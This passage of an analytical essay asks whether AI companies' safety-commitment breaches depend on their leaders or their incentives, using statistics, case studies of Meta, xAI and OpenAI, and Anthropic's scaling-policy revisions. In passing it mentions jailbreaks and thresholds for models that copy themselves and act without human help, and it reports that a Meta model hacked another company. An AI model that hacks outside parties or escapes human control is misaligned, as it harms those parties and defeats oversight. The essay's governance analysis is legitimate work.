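| Leverage (borrowing) | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.512 |
| Advertising | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.507 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | 0.572 | 0.253 | 0.060 |
| Return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 |
| Operating return on assets | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.707 |

Only cash holdings passed the usual 5% threshold. Even that result is weak, because with nine independent tests there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Administrative costs narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.060 and a large gap between the two fits, so the result does not rule out that chief executives influence them.

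Lack of data probably does not explain the weak results, because Berry and Fowler had more statistical power for chief executives than for world leaders. Their test usually misses effects that account for only 5% of the variation, but in most of their settings it reliably detects those that account for 15%. However, they point out that a null result means only that the leaders in the data performed alike. If companies hire carefully and end up with similar chief executives, the test will find no effect, even though a person picked at random would do far worse.

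Other researchers still find large effects. In *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 961 chief executives at 628 companies and concluded that chief executives explained more of the variation in company value than the company or its industry did. They tested their estimates for statistical significance and judged chance very unlikely to explain them. But ordinary significance tests can mistake a trend for an effect of leadership. When Berry and Fowler simulated data in which leaders had no effect but each year resembled the last, the standard test found leadership effects far too often, while their own test did not.

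### Shuffling does not remove endogenous turnover

The permutation test treats the timing of changes as unrelated to the outcome. If boards dismiss leaders after bad years, it can go wrong even when leaders make no difference at all. In the supplement to *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) work through a simple case. A share $p$ of all terms go well, purely by luck. Anyone whose first term goes badly loses the job, and nobody serves more than two terms. The average squared error is then

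$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p} \ \text{with the actual terms, and} \quad p\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p} \ \text{with shuffled ones.}$$

The errors for the actual and shuffled terms are equal only if $p$, the probability that a term goes well, is one half. If 80% of terms go well, shuffling makes the errors 1.6 times as large, so the test finds leadership effects that do not exist. This happens because each dismissed leader's record is a single bad term, which that leader's average fits perfectly. When good terms are rare, the bias runs the other way and can hide real effects.

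A company that usually avoids serious breaches but dismisses its chief executive after a scandal would resemble the 80% case. Berry and Fowler found that the bias was small in their data because the outcomes they studied had little bearing on whether chief executives kept their jobs. A one-standard-deviation change in any of the nine outcomes moved the yearly chance of replacement by at most 1.5 percentage points. For coaches in American professional football, a similar improvement in wins lowered that chance by 13 points. Nobody has measured how much breaches affect AI executives' job security, so it would be unsafe to assume that AI executives resemble other chief executives in this respect.

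A change of leader can also be disruptive in itself. If every new head of an AI unit delays launches for a few months while settling in, breaches will fall temporarily after each change even if all the leaders are identical. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, such transition costs produced misleading results in a test that compared the years around each change, but the permutation test was much less sensitive to them. Jones and Olken had anticipated this problem and also tried ignoring the first year or two after each death, and their results generally held.

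### A leader's average record says little about the leader

Even where leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Of about 650 who served at least three years and had complete growth data, only about 45 had a contribution distinguishable from zero. Some of those were obscure, and many famous reformers and villains were not among them.

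The obvious measure, average growth during the leader's time in office, did worse than assuming that all leaders were equally good. The figures that Easterly and Pennings used in their simulations show why. Leaders' true contributions had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, permanent differences between countries had one of 1 point, and luck in a single year had one of 5 points. Over a five-year term, the average therefore misses the leader's true contribution by a typical

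$$\sqrt{1^2 + \frac{5^2}{5}} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.4 \ \text{points}$$

while guessing zero for everyone misses by only 1.5. On these figures, a leader would have to serve more than 20 years before the average became the better guide. Long terms bring a different difficulty, because a country that has had one leader for decades offers little to compare that leader with. In the journal version, Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, still describe the average as "mostly useless" for this purpose.

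Breach records are noisy too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has ten commitments tested each year and an independent 20% chance of breaking each one. It will record between zero and four breaches in 97% of years. A chief executive with no breaches in their first year and a successor with four in theirs could easily be equally scrupulous.

Easterly and Pennings partly correct for this by shrinking each leader's average towards that of a typical leader, by a factor of about six. The right factor for breaches would depend on how much breaches vary by luck and between companies, which nobody has estimated. But any ranking of AI executives should be corrected in the same way, with the largest corrections for those who have served only briefly.

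### How many changes of leader would be enough

We can use the permutation test to work out how much AI developers' records could show about leadership. If each company has had only one chief executive throughout, there is only one possible order of leaders at each. The p-value is therefore 1, and we can learn nothing about leadership from the test, however many breaches or companies the record contains.

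| Changes of leader in the record | Orders with different fits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None at any company | 1 | 1 |
| One company, two leaders with equal terms | 1 | 1 |
| One company, two leaders with unequal terms | 2 | 1/2 |
| Four such companies | 16 | 1/16, or 0.063 |
| Five such companies | 32 | 1/32, or 0.031 |
| One company, four leaders with terms of four different lengths | 24 | 1/24, or 0.042 |

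A company whose two leaders served equally long terms adds nothing to the test, because swapping them divides the years in the same place. When the terms are unequal, each company doubles the number of possible orders, so at least five companies with one change each are needed to pass the 5% threshold. Recording breaches by month instead of by year does not help, since two leaders still have only two possible orders.

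A test on five companies would be passed only if the actual order fitted better at every one of them. A single exception raises the p-value to at least 2/32, or 0.063. If leaders did matter, and each company had an 80% chance of showing it (an invented figure), all five would show it only about a third of the time. Failing the test would therefore be only weak evidence that leaders don't matter. A test on the single company with four leaders needs fewer changes of leader, but its result would apply only to that company.

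Six AI developers would take a little over seven years to produce five changes of leader if their chief executives left at the rate in Berry and Fowler's data, about 11% a year. Some of those changes might happen at the same company, and founders who control their companies probably leave less often. An analyst could reach five changes sooner by including more developers, such as all twelve that had published frameworks by December 2025, but that would bring in companies under less competitive pressure.

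Departures that happen by chance would be better evidence than departures that boards arranged, but they are even rarer. Jones and Olken found only 57 in data covering 130 countries and more than half a century.

To allow for common shocks such as a new safety law, Berry and Fowler usually subtract each year's average across all companies before running the test. This works less well with six companies, because each one makes up a sixth of the average.

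### Keeping a promise is a different kind of outcome

Most of these studies concern economic growth, company finances or profits. A null result for chief executives on borrowing or return on assets does not necessarily carry over to safety commitments, because a leader may have much more control over one outcome than another. Berry and Fowler, for example, found that American governors affected how much revenue their states raised, but found no evidence that they affected income or employment. A governor can propose a tax, while employment depends on millions of other people. Delaying a release until the tests are complete seems more like proposing a tax, since one person can sometimes make that decision, whereas profits also depend on customers and rivals.

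The strong results for autocrats don't automatically apply to AI developers either. They do suggest looking for leadership effects where nobody can overrule the leader, which in this industry would mean founders with voting control rather than heads of divisions. But the analogy is loose, and such founders are also the leaders least likely to be replaced, so there may be no change of leader to study. Easterly and Pennings found a related problem with countries, where leaders' contributions to growth varied more in autocracies, but growth there was also so erratic that individual autocrats were no easier to assess.

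Research on military alliances is more directly about promise-keeping. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studies whether governments maintain their alliances after a change of leader, and separates out cases in which the new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous leader. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that such leaders may change foreign policy, but that democracies tend to be more consistent because their rules for selecting leaders and making policy limit both the incentive and the opportunity to change course.

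A company's investors, controlling owners and largest customers resemble these domestic interests. A successor who answers to the same board and depends on the same sources of money therefore offers a cleaner comparison than one who arrives with new investors, especially if the old leader left for reasons unrelated to safety or performance.

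## Examine changes of leader, and of incentives, inside AI developers

AI developers have had few changes of leader, and in most of them an owner or a board chose the timing and the successor. Comparing a company before and after a change is still worthwhile, but other things tend to change too. In the year around a new leader's appointment, the company may also get a new owner, develop a stronger model and become subject to a new law.

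The analyst should do four things before looking at the results:

1. Date the change. The date that matters is the day the new leader gained authority over the commitments. It helps to add the date of the first model built mainly under the new leader, because a model released a month after an appointment is mostly the predecessor's work.
2. List what else changed within a year on either side, including owners, funding, products, law, rivals' models and senior staff.
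3. Choose the outcome, and write down how large a change would count. An analyst who picks the outcome afterwards can nearly always find one that moved.
4. Find a company that kept its leader and faced similar pressures, and subtract its change over the same period.

If $M$ is the outcome at the company with the new leader and $C$ the outcome at the comparison company, the estimate is

$$(M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

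Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of shocks common to both companies, but only if the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that assumption directly, though similar changes at both companies in earlier years make it more plausible.

### Meta gets a new head of AI

Meta's change of leader began with the lukewarm reception of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg started asking Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, for advice. Witman reports that Wang sent him a memo recommending a small, very talented team, and that Zuckerberg was prepared to rebuild from scratch. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and made Wang its first chief AI officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. This was endogenous turnover,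 since Zuckerberg already disliked the company's course and might have changed it with somebody else in charge. The post was also new, so Wang has no predecessor in it.

The second date is 8 April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, and presented its new safety framework, which applies to both open and closed models. Meta also promised safety reports on its most capable models (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026).

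The first of those reports contains the best evidence of Wang's influence. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk ratings. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found it unclear who at Meta held such authority. Meta's testers rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards because they could not rule out that it would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Under the framework, Meta then had to bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower" before release, so it built in refusals of dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse.

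The institute's index is the obvious outcome to use. In it, Meta rose from a D and sixth place to a D+ and fourth place. Its grades by domain show where the change came from. xAI is a useful contrast because it moved the other way.

| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
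| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |
| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

This is a poor before-and-after comparison. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition on 8 November 2025, about five months after Wang arrived, so both columns describe Meta under Wang. At best, they show a delayed effect of his arrival, through his laboratory's first model and framework. The change in rank is even less informative, because Meta would have come fourth in July even with its old score of 1.10, as the scores of the companies just above it had fallen.

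Part of the rise also came from Meta returning the institute's survey for the July edition, which it had not done for the December one. A reply counts as one of the ten indicators for information sharing, the domain where Meta gained most, and reviewers use the answers as evidence in other domains. Replying did make Meta more open, but it has little bearing on whether Meta keeps its commitments.

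The two indicators that the institute added in July probably did not help Meta, because both belong to current harms, where its grade fell.

The estimate depends heavily on which companies Meta is compared with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their leaders between the two cut-off dates, and their scores fell by an average of 0.04. Meta's score rose by 0.22, a gain of 0.26 relative to theirs. But Meta started far below those three. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud started close to Meta and fell by an average of 0.30, which would put Meta's relative gain at 0.52. They are a poor match in other ways, because Chinese law governs much of what they do. Together, these comparisons suggest that Meta improved relative to its rivals by about a quarter to half of a grade point.

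The index also doesn't cover what happened next, because its evidence ends in June 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August a Meta model hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published the essay. An analyst who counted incidents through the autumn would be slower to credit Wang with an improvement.

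### What else could explain Meta's improvement

Meta's previous models had been open, meaning anyone could download their weights, but it did not release Muse Spark's. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and repair the safeguards, whereas anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Meta left such retraining out of its April assessment because users had no access to the weights. The institute had advised Meta in December to be more cautious about releasing them, so any leader who closed the model could have expected some credit.

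Wang may have been behind that decision. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, dates Meta's turn away from open models to the period after the Scale AI deal. But Meta later returned to releasing open models without changing its AI chief. In August, Zuckerberg argued for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it, and Meta announced that it would open a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open that model. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Wang was still chief AI officer in late November, when The New Indian Express covered his warning about superintelligence. So even if his arrival explains why Meta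 closed its models, something else must explain why it reopened them, most likely Zuckerberg's own views.

The October release also belongs in the breach record, at least as an open question. In April Meta had promised additional reports on any version of Muse Spark with a distinct risk profile, and a version with public weights surely has one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) links to detailed results in a model card and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The delay is a breach only if Meta had committed to publishing the full report by the day of release. The analyst would have to check the framework then in force, which Meta had renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

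New laws explain some of the expansion of Meta's framework, since other developers also expanded theirs, without changing leaders, when SB 53 and the European rules took effect. The laws explain less of Meta's decision to close the model. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, so Meta had little to gain or lose under it by keeping the weights private.

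Muse Spark was also much more capable than Meta's earlier models. A more capable model is more likely to cross a danger threshold, and the company must then add safeguards and describe them. Under the same framework, Meta would have had much less to do for a weak model, and an observer might have mistaken that for a lack of interest in safety.

Finally, Zuckerberg never gave up control. He holds 61% of the votes and decides how much Wang can spend. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied AI unit that reports to the chief technology officer instead of to Wang. Kahn reports that many observers took this as a sign that Zuckerberg was hedging against relying too heavily on Wang. In August Zuckerberg announced that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. If that board gets real power, Wang will lose some of the authority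 that makes it plausible to credit him with any improvement. The date the board starts work is worth recording as a separate change.

Financial pressure on Meta grew throughout. The company expects to invest $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure, according to Witman. Its grade still improved, which is slight evidence against the simple view that financial pressure leads companies to cut corners.

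Wang probably affected the framework, because he led the laboratory that used it and helped decide the risk ratings. How much he added depends on what Meta would have written without him. The company had published its first framework in February 2025, four months before he arrived, and its staff may already have been working on a successor. Drafts from that spring would be more informative than another year of grades, because if they already covered loss of control, Wang's arrival was not the reason it was included.

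### xAI keeps its leader and loses ground

Elon Musk led xAI throughout its decline in grade from a D to an F and in rank from fourth to seventh, so his long-standing worry about AI cannot by itself explain the decline.

Several other things changed in February 2026. SpaceX bought xAI at the start of the month, ahead of a planned stock market listing (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Eight days later Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced that he was leaving. Nolan (2026, *X-odus*) counted two cofounders and at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. Curry (2026, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*) reported that half of the founding team had now gone, most within a year.

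The day after Ba's announcement, Musk reorganised xAI around its chatbot, coding, video and a software project run by AI agents, with none of the four areas devoted to safety. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

xAI's safety practices were poor before any of these events, which weakens the events as an explanation. It released Grok 4 without safety reports in July 2025. By December, the reviewers had complained that its framework did not specify how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. They made nearly the same complaint the following July, but lowered the framework grade from D+ to D.

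Some of the fall may come from measurement. xAI answered the December survey but not the July one, while Meta did the reverse. Roughly three-quarters of xAI's decline, estimated by converting letter grades back into numbers, came from governance and information sharing, the two domains that depend most on what a company discloses. Missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because DeepSeek answered neither survey and fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's 0.52.

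Two of the eight December reviewers also did not return to the panel, and one new reviewer joined. Compared again with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had started near it, xAI fell by about 0.22 more. That extra fall has to be divided among the purchase, the departures, the reorganisation and the unanswered survey.

Musk could be responsible for a decline in xAI's safety work even though he stayed as leader, because a leader who stays can still make new decisions. He controlled both parties to the merger and announced the reorganisation himself. If those decisions weakened the safety work, they are part of his effect on the company. xAI also arguably did change leaders, if the person who matters for safety commitments is the head of safety.

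This case is also a weak test of the incentives explanation. Joining SpaceX gave xAI a richer parent, which should reduce the pressure to rush, but a coming listing should increase it. The result would offer some support if someone had correctly predicted before February which effect would be larger. Without such a prediction, the explanation can be made to fit either outcome.

### OpenAI's changes above and below Altman

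On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, replaced him on an interim basis, followed by Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

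Sam Altman's five-day removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, the industry's most famous change of leader, is almost worthless as a test of the chief executive's effect. Nobody can estimate a breach rate from five days, in which the company may not have faced a single decision about a commitment. OpenAI had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that July, but it did not publish the first version of its Preparedness Framework until December. The interim leaders were also trying to stop the company from falling apart, so one could infer little from their behavior about how they would have run it.

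The change of board lasted longer and is more promising as a test. Altman was chief executive before and after it, so a change of chief executive alone could not explain a lasting change in conduct. But there were only about four months of public commitments before the crisis to compare with the years since. The new directors also took over just after the staff and Microsoft had shown that they could reverse a board's decision. If the new board supervised Altman more loosely, that might reflect its members' opinions or the lesson they drew from their predecessors' defeat.

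In 2026 senior people left both the product and the safety sides of OpenAI. Altman stayed, so these departures cannot be used to test his effect, but they could be used to test the effect of the people who left. The main difficulty is reverse causation. If breaches increase after a safety executive resigns, the executive may have been preventing them, or may have resigned on seeing that the company was about to commit them. Public resignation letters cannot be used to tell which happened, because an executive who resigned for the second reason would naturally describe having prevented breaches.

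An analyst can compare the commitments that a departing leader controlled with those that the leader did not. If the head of safety reporting leaves, for example, the loss of that person should make safety reports later or thinner but should not change how well the company protects its model weights. If both get worse together, a wider cause is more likely, such as a shortage of money or a new instruction from the top. The analyst needs to assign commitments to people before the departure, using organisation charts and the policies themselves. The comparison is harder if product leaders leave at the same time, because the company may then release fewer models and so have fewer occasions to keep or break its promises.

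### Follow leaders who move

When a leader leaves one developer to run another, analysts can study two changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company breaks 10% of its tested commitments under one leader and 20% after she leaves, and that her new company's rate falls from 30% to 20% when she arrives. Either change alone could have many causes. Together they are stronger evidence of her influence, because someone who doubts it needs a separate reason for each change, and both reasons must fit the timing. Such reasons may still exist, since the second company's improvement may reflect the priorities of the board that chose her, and the first company may have declined because she took her best people with her.

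Mustafa Suleyman comes closest to a real example. He co-founded DeepMind, left Google in 2022 to start the AI company Inflection, and moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Inflection and Microsoft signed the same White House commitments on the same day in July 2023, so in his case an analyst could judge one leader at two companies against identical wording.

Other differences complicate the comparison. Suleyman led Inflection for only about eight months after it signed. When he left, most of the staff went with him and Inflection turned to selling AI services to other businesses, so its later conduct is that of a different kind of company. He was Inflection's chief executive but answered to Satya Nadella at Microsoft. Ali Farhadi now leads the team that builds Microsoft's frontier models, so the analyst would also have to establish which releases Suleyman controlled.

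The White House commitments call for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models. For each such model released under Suleyman at either company, an analyst could at least check whether a report appeared and how soon. A consistent pattern would be modest evidence of a personal style, especially if other Microsoft divisions behaved differently during the same period.

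Wang is another possible case, because Scale AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, while he ran it. But Scale AI mostly supplied data and testing to other developers, so few of the promises about releasing powerful models would have applied to it. Dario Amodei held a senior post at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, but he left OpenAI before commitments of this kind existed.

### Use the stock market listings as planned tests

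A stock market listing changes a company's incentives on a known date, and the leader usually stays. Anthropic listed in November 2026 with Amodei in charge, and OpenAI can serve as the comparison while it remains unlisted. If OpenAI eventually lists under Altman, Anthropic can serve as the comparison for that change. If conduct worsened at each company after its own listing but not after the other's, a shock common to both would be an unlikely cause.

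Here is what each explanation predicts, if we take the incentives explanation to mean that public shareholders will push for faster growth.

| Outcome | If incentives matter most | If the leader matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tested commitments broken | Rises at each company after its own listing | Stays near its earlier level at both |
| Time between the end of safety tests and release | Shortens, especially when quarterly results are due | Shows no pattern around results |
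| Wording of commitments | Firm promises become conditional once a listing is in prospect | Changes follow shifts in the leader's stated views |

Someone could also argue that a stock market listing will improve conduct, because shareholders can sue a listed company for misleading them, which makes a public promise about safety more expensive to break. Lawyers worried about such suits might equally advise the company to promise less. An incentives explanation that allows for all of these possibilities can't be proved wrong, so its supporters have to say in advance which they expect.

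The leadership explanation has an unfair advantage in this test, because it predicts no change, and a small sample will often fail to reveal a change that is really there. Suppose, with invented figures, that each company has 20 commitments tested a year. After its listing, Anthropic's underlying breach rate rises from 10% to 18%, while OpenAI's rises from 15% to 17%. The true effect of the listing is then 6 percentage points. If each breach is independent, the standard error of the estimate is

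$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.18 \times 0.82 + 0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.17 \times 0.83}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 points, so luck would easily hide the effect. Each company would need about 560 tested commitments a year to make the estimate twice its standard error. This is a good reason to measure the time between tests and release as well, or the share of promised tests that a company had finished on release day. Those outcomes can register a small loss of care that causes no breach.

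The change in incentives is hard to date because executives and investors plan a listing long before the first day of trading, so the pressure may begin with the decision to list. Anthropic removed its pause promise in February 2026, and only internal documents could show whether the pressure had begun by then. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell their shares, so their incentives change again when that restriction ends. A listed company must also disclose more about its risks, so the main count should include only breaches that outsiders would have noticed without those disclosures.

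Before the results come in, an analyst should record and date the commitments in force and their exact wording, who counts as the leader, when the incentive changed, which outcomes matter, how large a change would count, and which company provides the comparison. Having a supporter of each explanation sign the predictions would also help. Anthropic's listing is only weeks old, so the results of its first year as a public company are still unknown, but the earlier part of its record has to come from archived policies and release dates. For OpenAI, an analyst can start collecting data for the "before" period now.

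## Put leaders' statements and policy revisions in order of date

The stock market listings will take years to produce results, but many of the decisions people argue about have already happened. For a single decision, such as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, an analyst can ask what the company's leaders believed and when they first said so. If a leader stated a belief well before the decision, and paid a price for stating it, the belief could have been a cause. If nobody mentioned it until the announcement, it may be a justification that someone prepared for the occasion. (It may also be sincere. People act on beliefs they have never published, so a late statement is weak evidence, not proof of dishonesty.)

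The relevant date is when the company decided on the revision, which is usually before it announced it. For example, a chief executive might say in an April speech that voluntary promises are useless, and her company might drop one in June. That order suggests her belief came before the decision, but if the company's lawyers started drafting the new text in January, she may have been preparing the public for a change already under way.

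There also needs to be evidence linking a leader's early belief to the decision, because a leader can think for ten years that a promise is foolish and still drop it only because the money has run out.

### Rank the evidence

Some statements deserve more trust than others. Roughly in order, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Private records from before the decision**, such as emails, minutes and drafts. Their authors were not addressing the public and could not know how things would turn out. Outsiders seldom see them except through lawsuits, and then each side quotes the passages that help it. Musk's suit against OpenAI brought out years of emails among the founders in this way.
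2. **Testimony under oath.** Lying about a fact is a crime, and in court an opponent can cross-examine the witness. An oath does much less for opinions and predictions, which nobody can easily prove false.
3. **Costly public statements from before the decision.** Anthropic's limits on military use belong here, because the company lost a contract over them.
4. **Launch-day explanations.** The company chooses the words, and it would want to sound reasonable whatever its motive.
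5. **Later recollection.** Memory tends to adjust to what happened next.

The order is only a guide. A recollection that embarrasses the speaker can be worth more than a launch-day explanation that flatters the company.

### Test each explanation by the traces it should leave

Political scientists call this method process tracing. The analyst takes one case, lists the steps that would have led to the outcome under each explanation, and looks for the evidence each step should have left.

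A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is right. If a chief executive dropped a promise because of a rival's new model, she must have known about the model before she decided. An explanation that fails this test is almost certainly wrong, but passing adds little support because other explanations may pass too. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were right, such as board minutes recording that she gave the rival's model as her reason. Finding such minutes would nearly settle the matter, but not finding them means little because most decisions leave no such record.

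Most evidence is less decisive than either and only shifts the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if explanation A is right})}{P(\text{evidence if explanation B is right})}$$

An invented company has dropped a promise, and an analyst is weighing two explanations: (A) its leader had come to think the promise was a mistake, or (B) the delays had become too expensive. The analyst starts with even odds, then finds an internal note, written six months before the decision, in which the leader argues that the promise does harm. If the probability of such a note is 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, the odds move to 3:1 in favour of A, or a 75% probability.

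Now suppose the only evidence is a launch-day statement in which the leader calls the promise a mistake. A leader who believed it was a mistake would probably say so (0.9), but so would one who was short of money (0.8). Even odds that the leader believed it become 1.1:1, or a probability of 53%.

Analysts can go wrong by counting the same statement repeatedly. Ten interviews from the same script should count once, because treating them as independent would multiply the odds by $1.125^{10}$, or about 3.2, which is more than the internal note did.

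How much the absence of a note counts as evidence depends on how likely the analyst was to see the note if it existed. If an analyst has searched all the leader's files and found no note, the probability of that result is 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B, so even odds fall to 1:2. An outsider who had only a 5% chance of seeing the note if it existed would fail to see it 97% of the time under A and 99% under B, so its absence gives the outsider almost no evidence.

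### Anthropic's promise to pause, version by version

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic rated its own models at the time ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act without human help. Before training such a model, the policy required Anthropic to make its model weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before deploying one, Anthropic had to have leading experts try, and fail, to get dangerous help from it.

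The company committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include that promise.

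Anthropic made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an outside comparison of government guidance with company policy, also treated the exception as narrow. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous.

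| Date in force | Version | Promise | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Extreme emergency only |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Never train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
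| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Same | No recorded change |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Same | No recorded change |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Part of the promise itself |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases | Same |

Anthropic made its promise depend on competitors in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's exception, but the change is easy to miss. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents version 2.0 as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment" on safeguards. The change log at the back of the policy describes that month's most notable changes at length but omits the wider exception. Williams and Freund found it by comparing the old and new policy texts. Anyone who relied on the announcement or the log would date Anthropic's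 retreat to February 2026, 16 months too late.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions just before the original commitments would have mattered. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its policy, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month. This timing fits a company that wanted to escape its promises, but it also fits one whose engineers had only just tried to carry them out and found problems.

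### What version 3.0 removed and added

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could lower, but under version 3.0 it begins at a lower level that it may raise. Anthropic also changed the protection of model weights against the most capable states from its own obligation to a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped its commitment to present an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

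In return, Anthropic added a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint part of the board, must both approve the report. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of these reports. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

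Anthropic partly answered its critics 37 days later by adding in version 3.1 that it might pause even outside the listed cases. By July, it had revised this to say it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification. Even so, an undertaking to consider pausing is much weaker than a promise to pause.

### Competition or design flaws

People at Anthropic explained the revision in different ways. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, gave the shortest explanation in an interview that TIME published on the day of release, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said competitors were "blazing ahead" and argued that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports.

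In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but did not show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company could not on its own meet the requirements for more dangerous models. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

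Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version and took significant responsibility for it. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and that the change was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. He denied that it was a response to a new danger or to a recent loss of hope in regulation.

Karnofsky argues that a safety policy works when it sets an ambitious but achievable target. He considers the ASL-3 requirement to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) such a target, and thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without it. In his view, the security targets for the next levels were out of reach. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of needing them within two years, and he saw no way to meet them in that time without stopping development, perhaps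 for years. He argues that staff therefore had no useful goal to work towards. They also knew that an honest finding of danger could oblige the company to stop, which put pressure on the risk assessment.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would encourage its rivals and make Anthropic look alarmist. But risk assessment would be under pressure even without rivals, because any company loses money when it pauses.

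### What the dates show about these reasons

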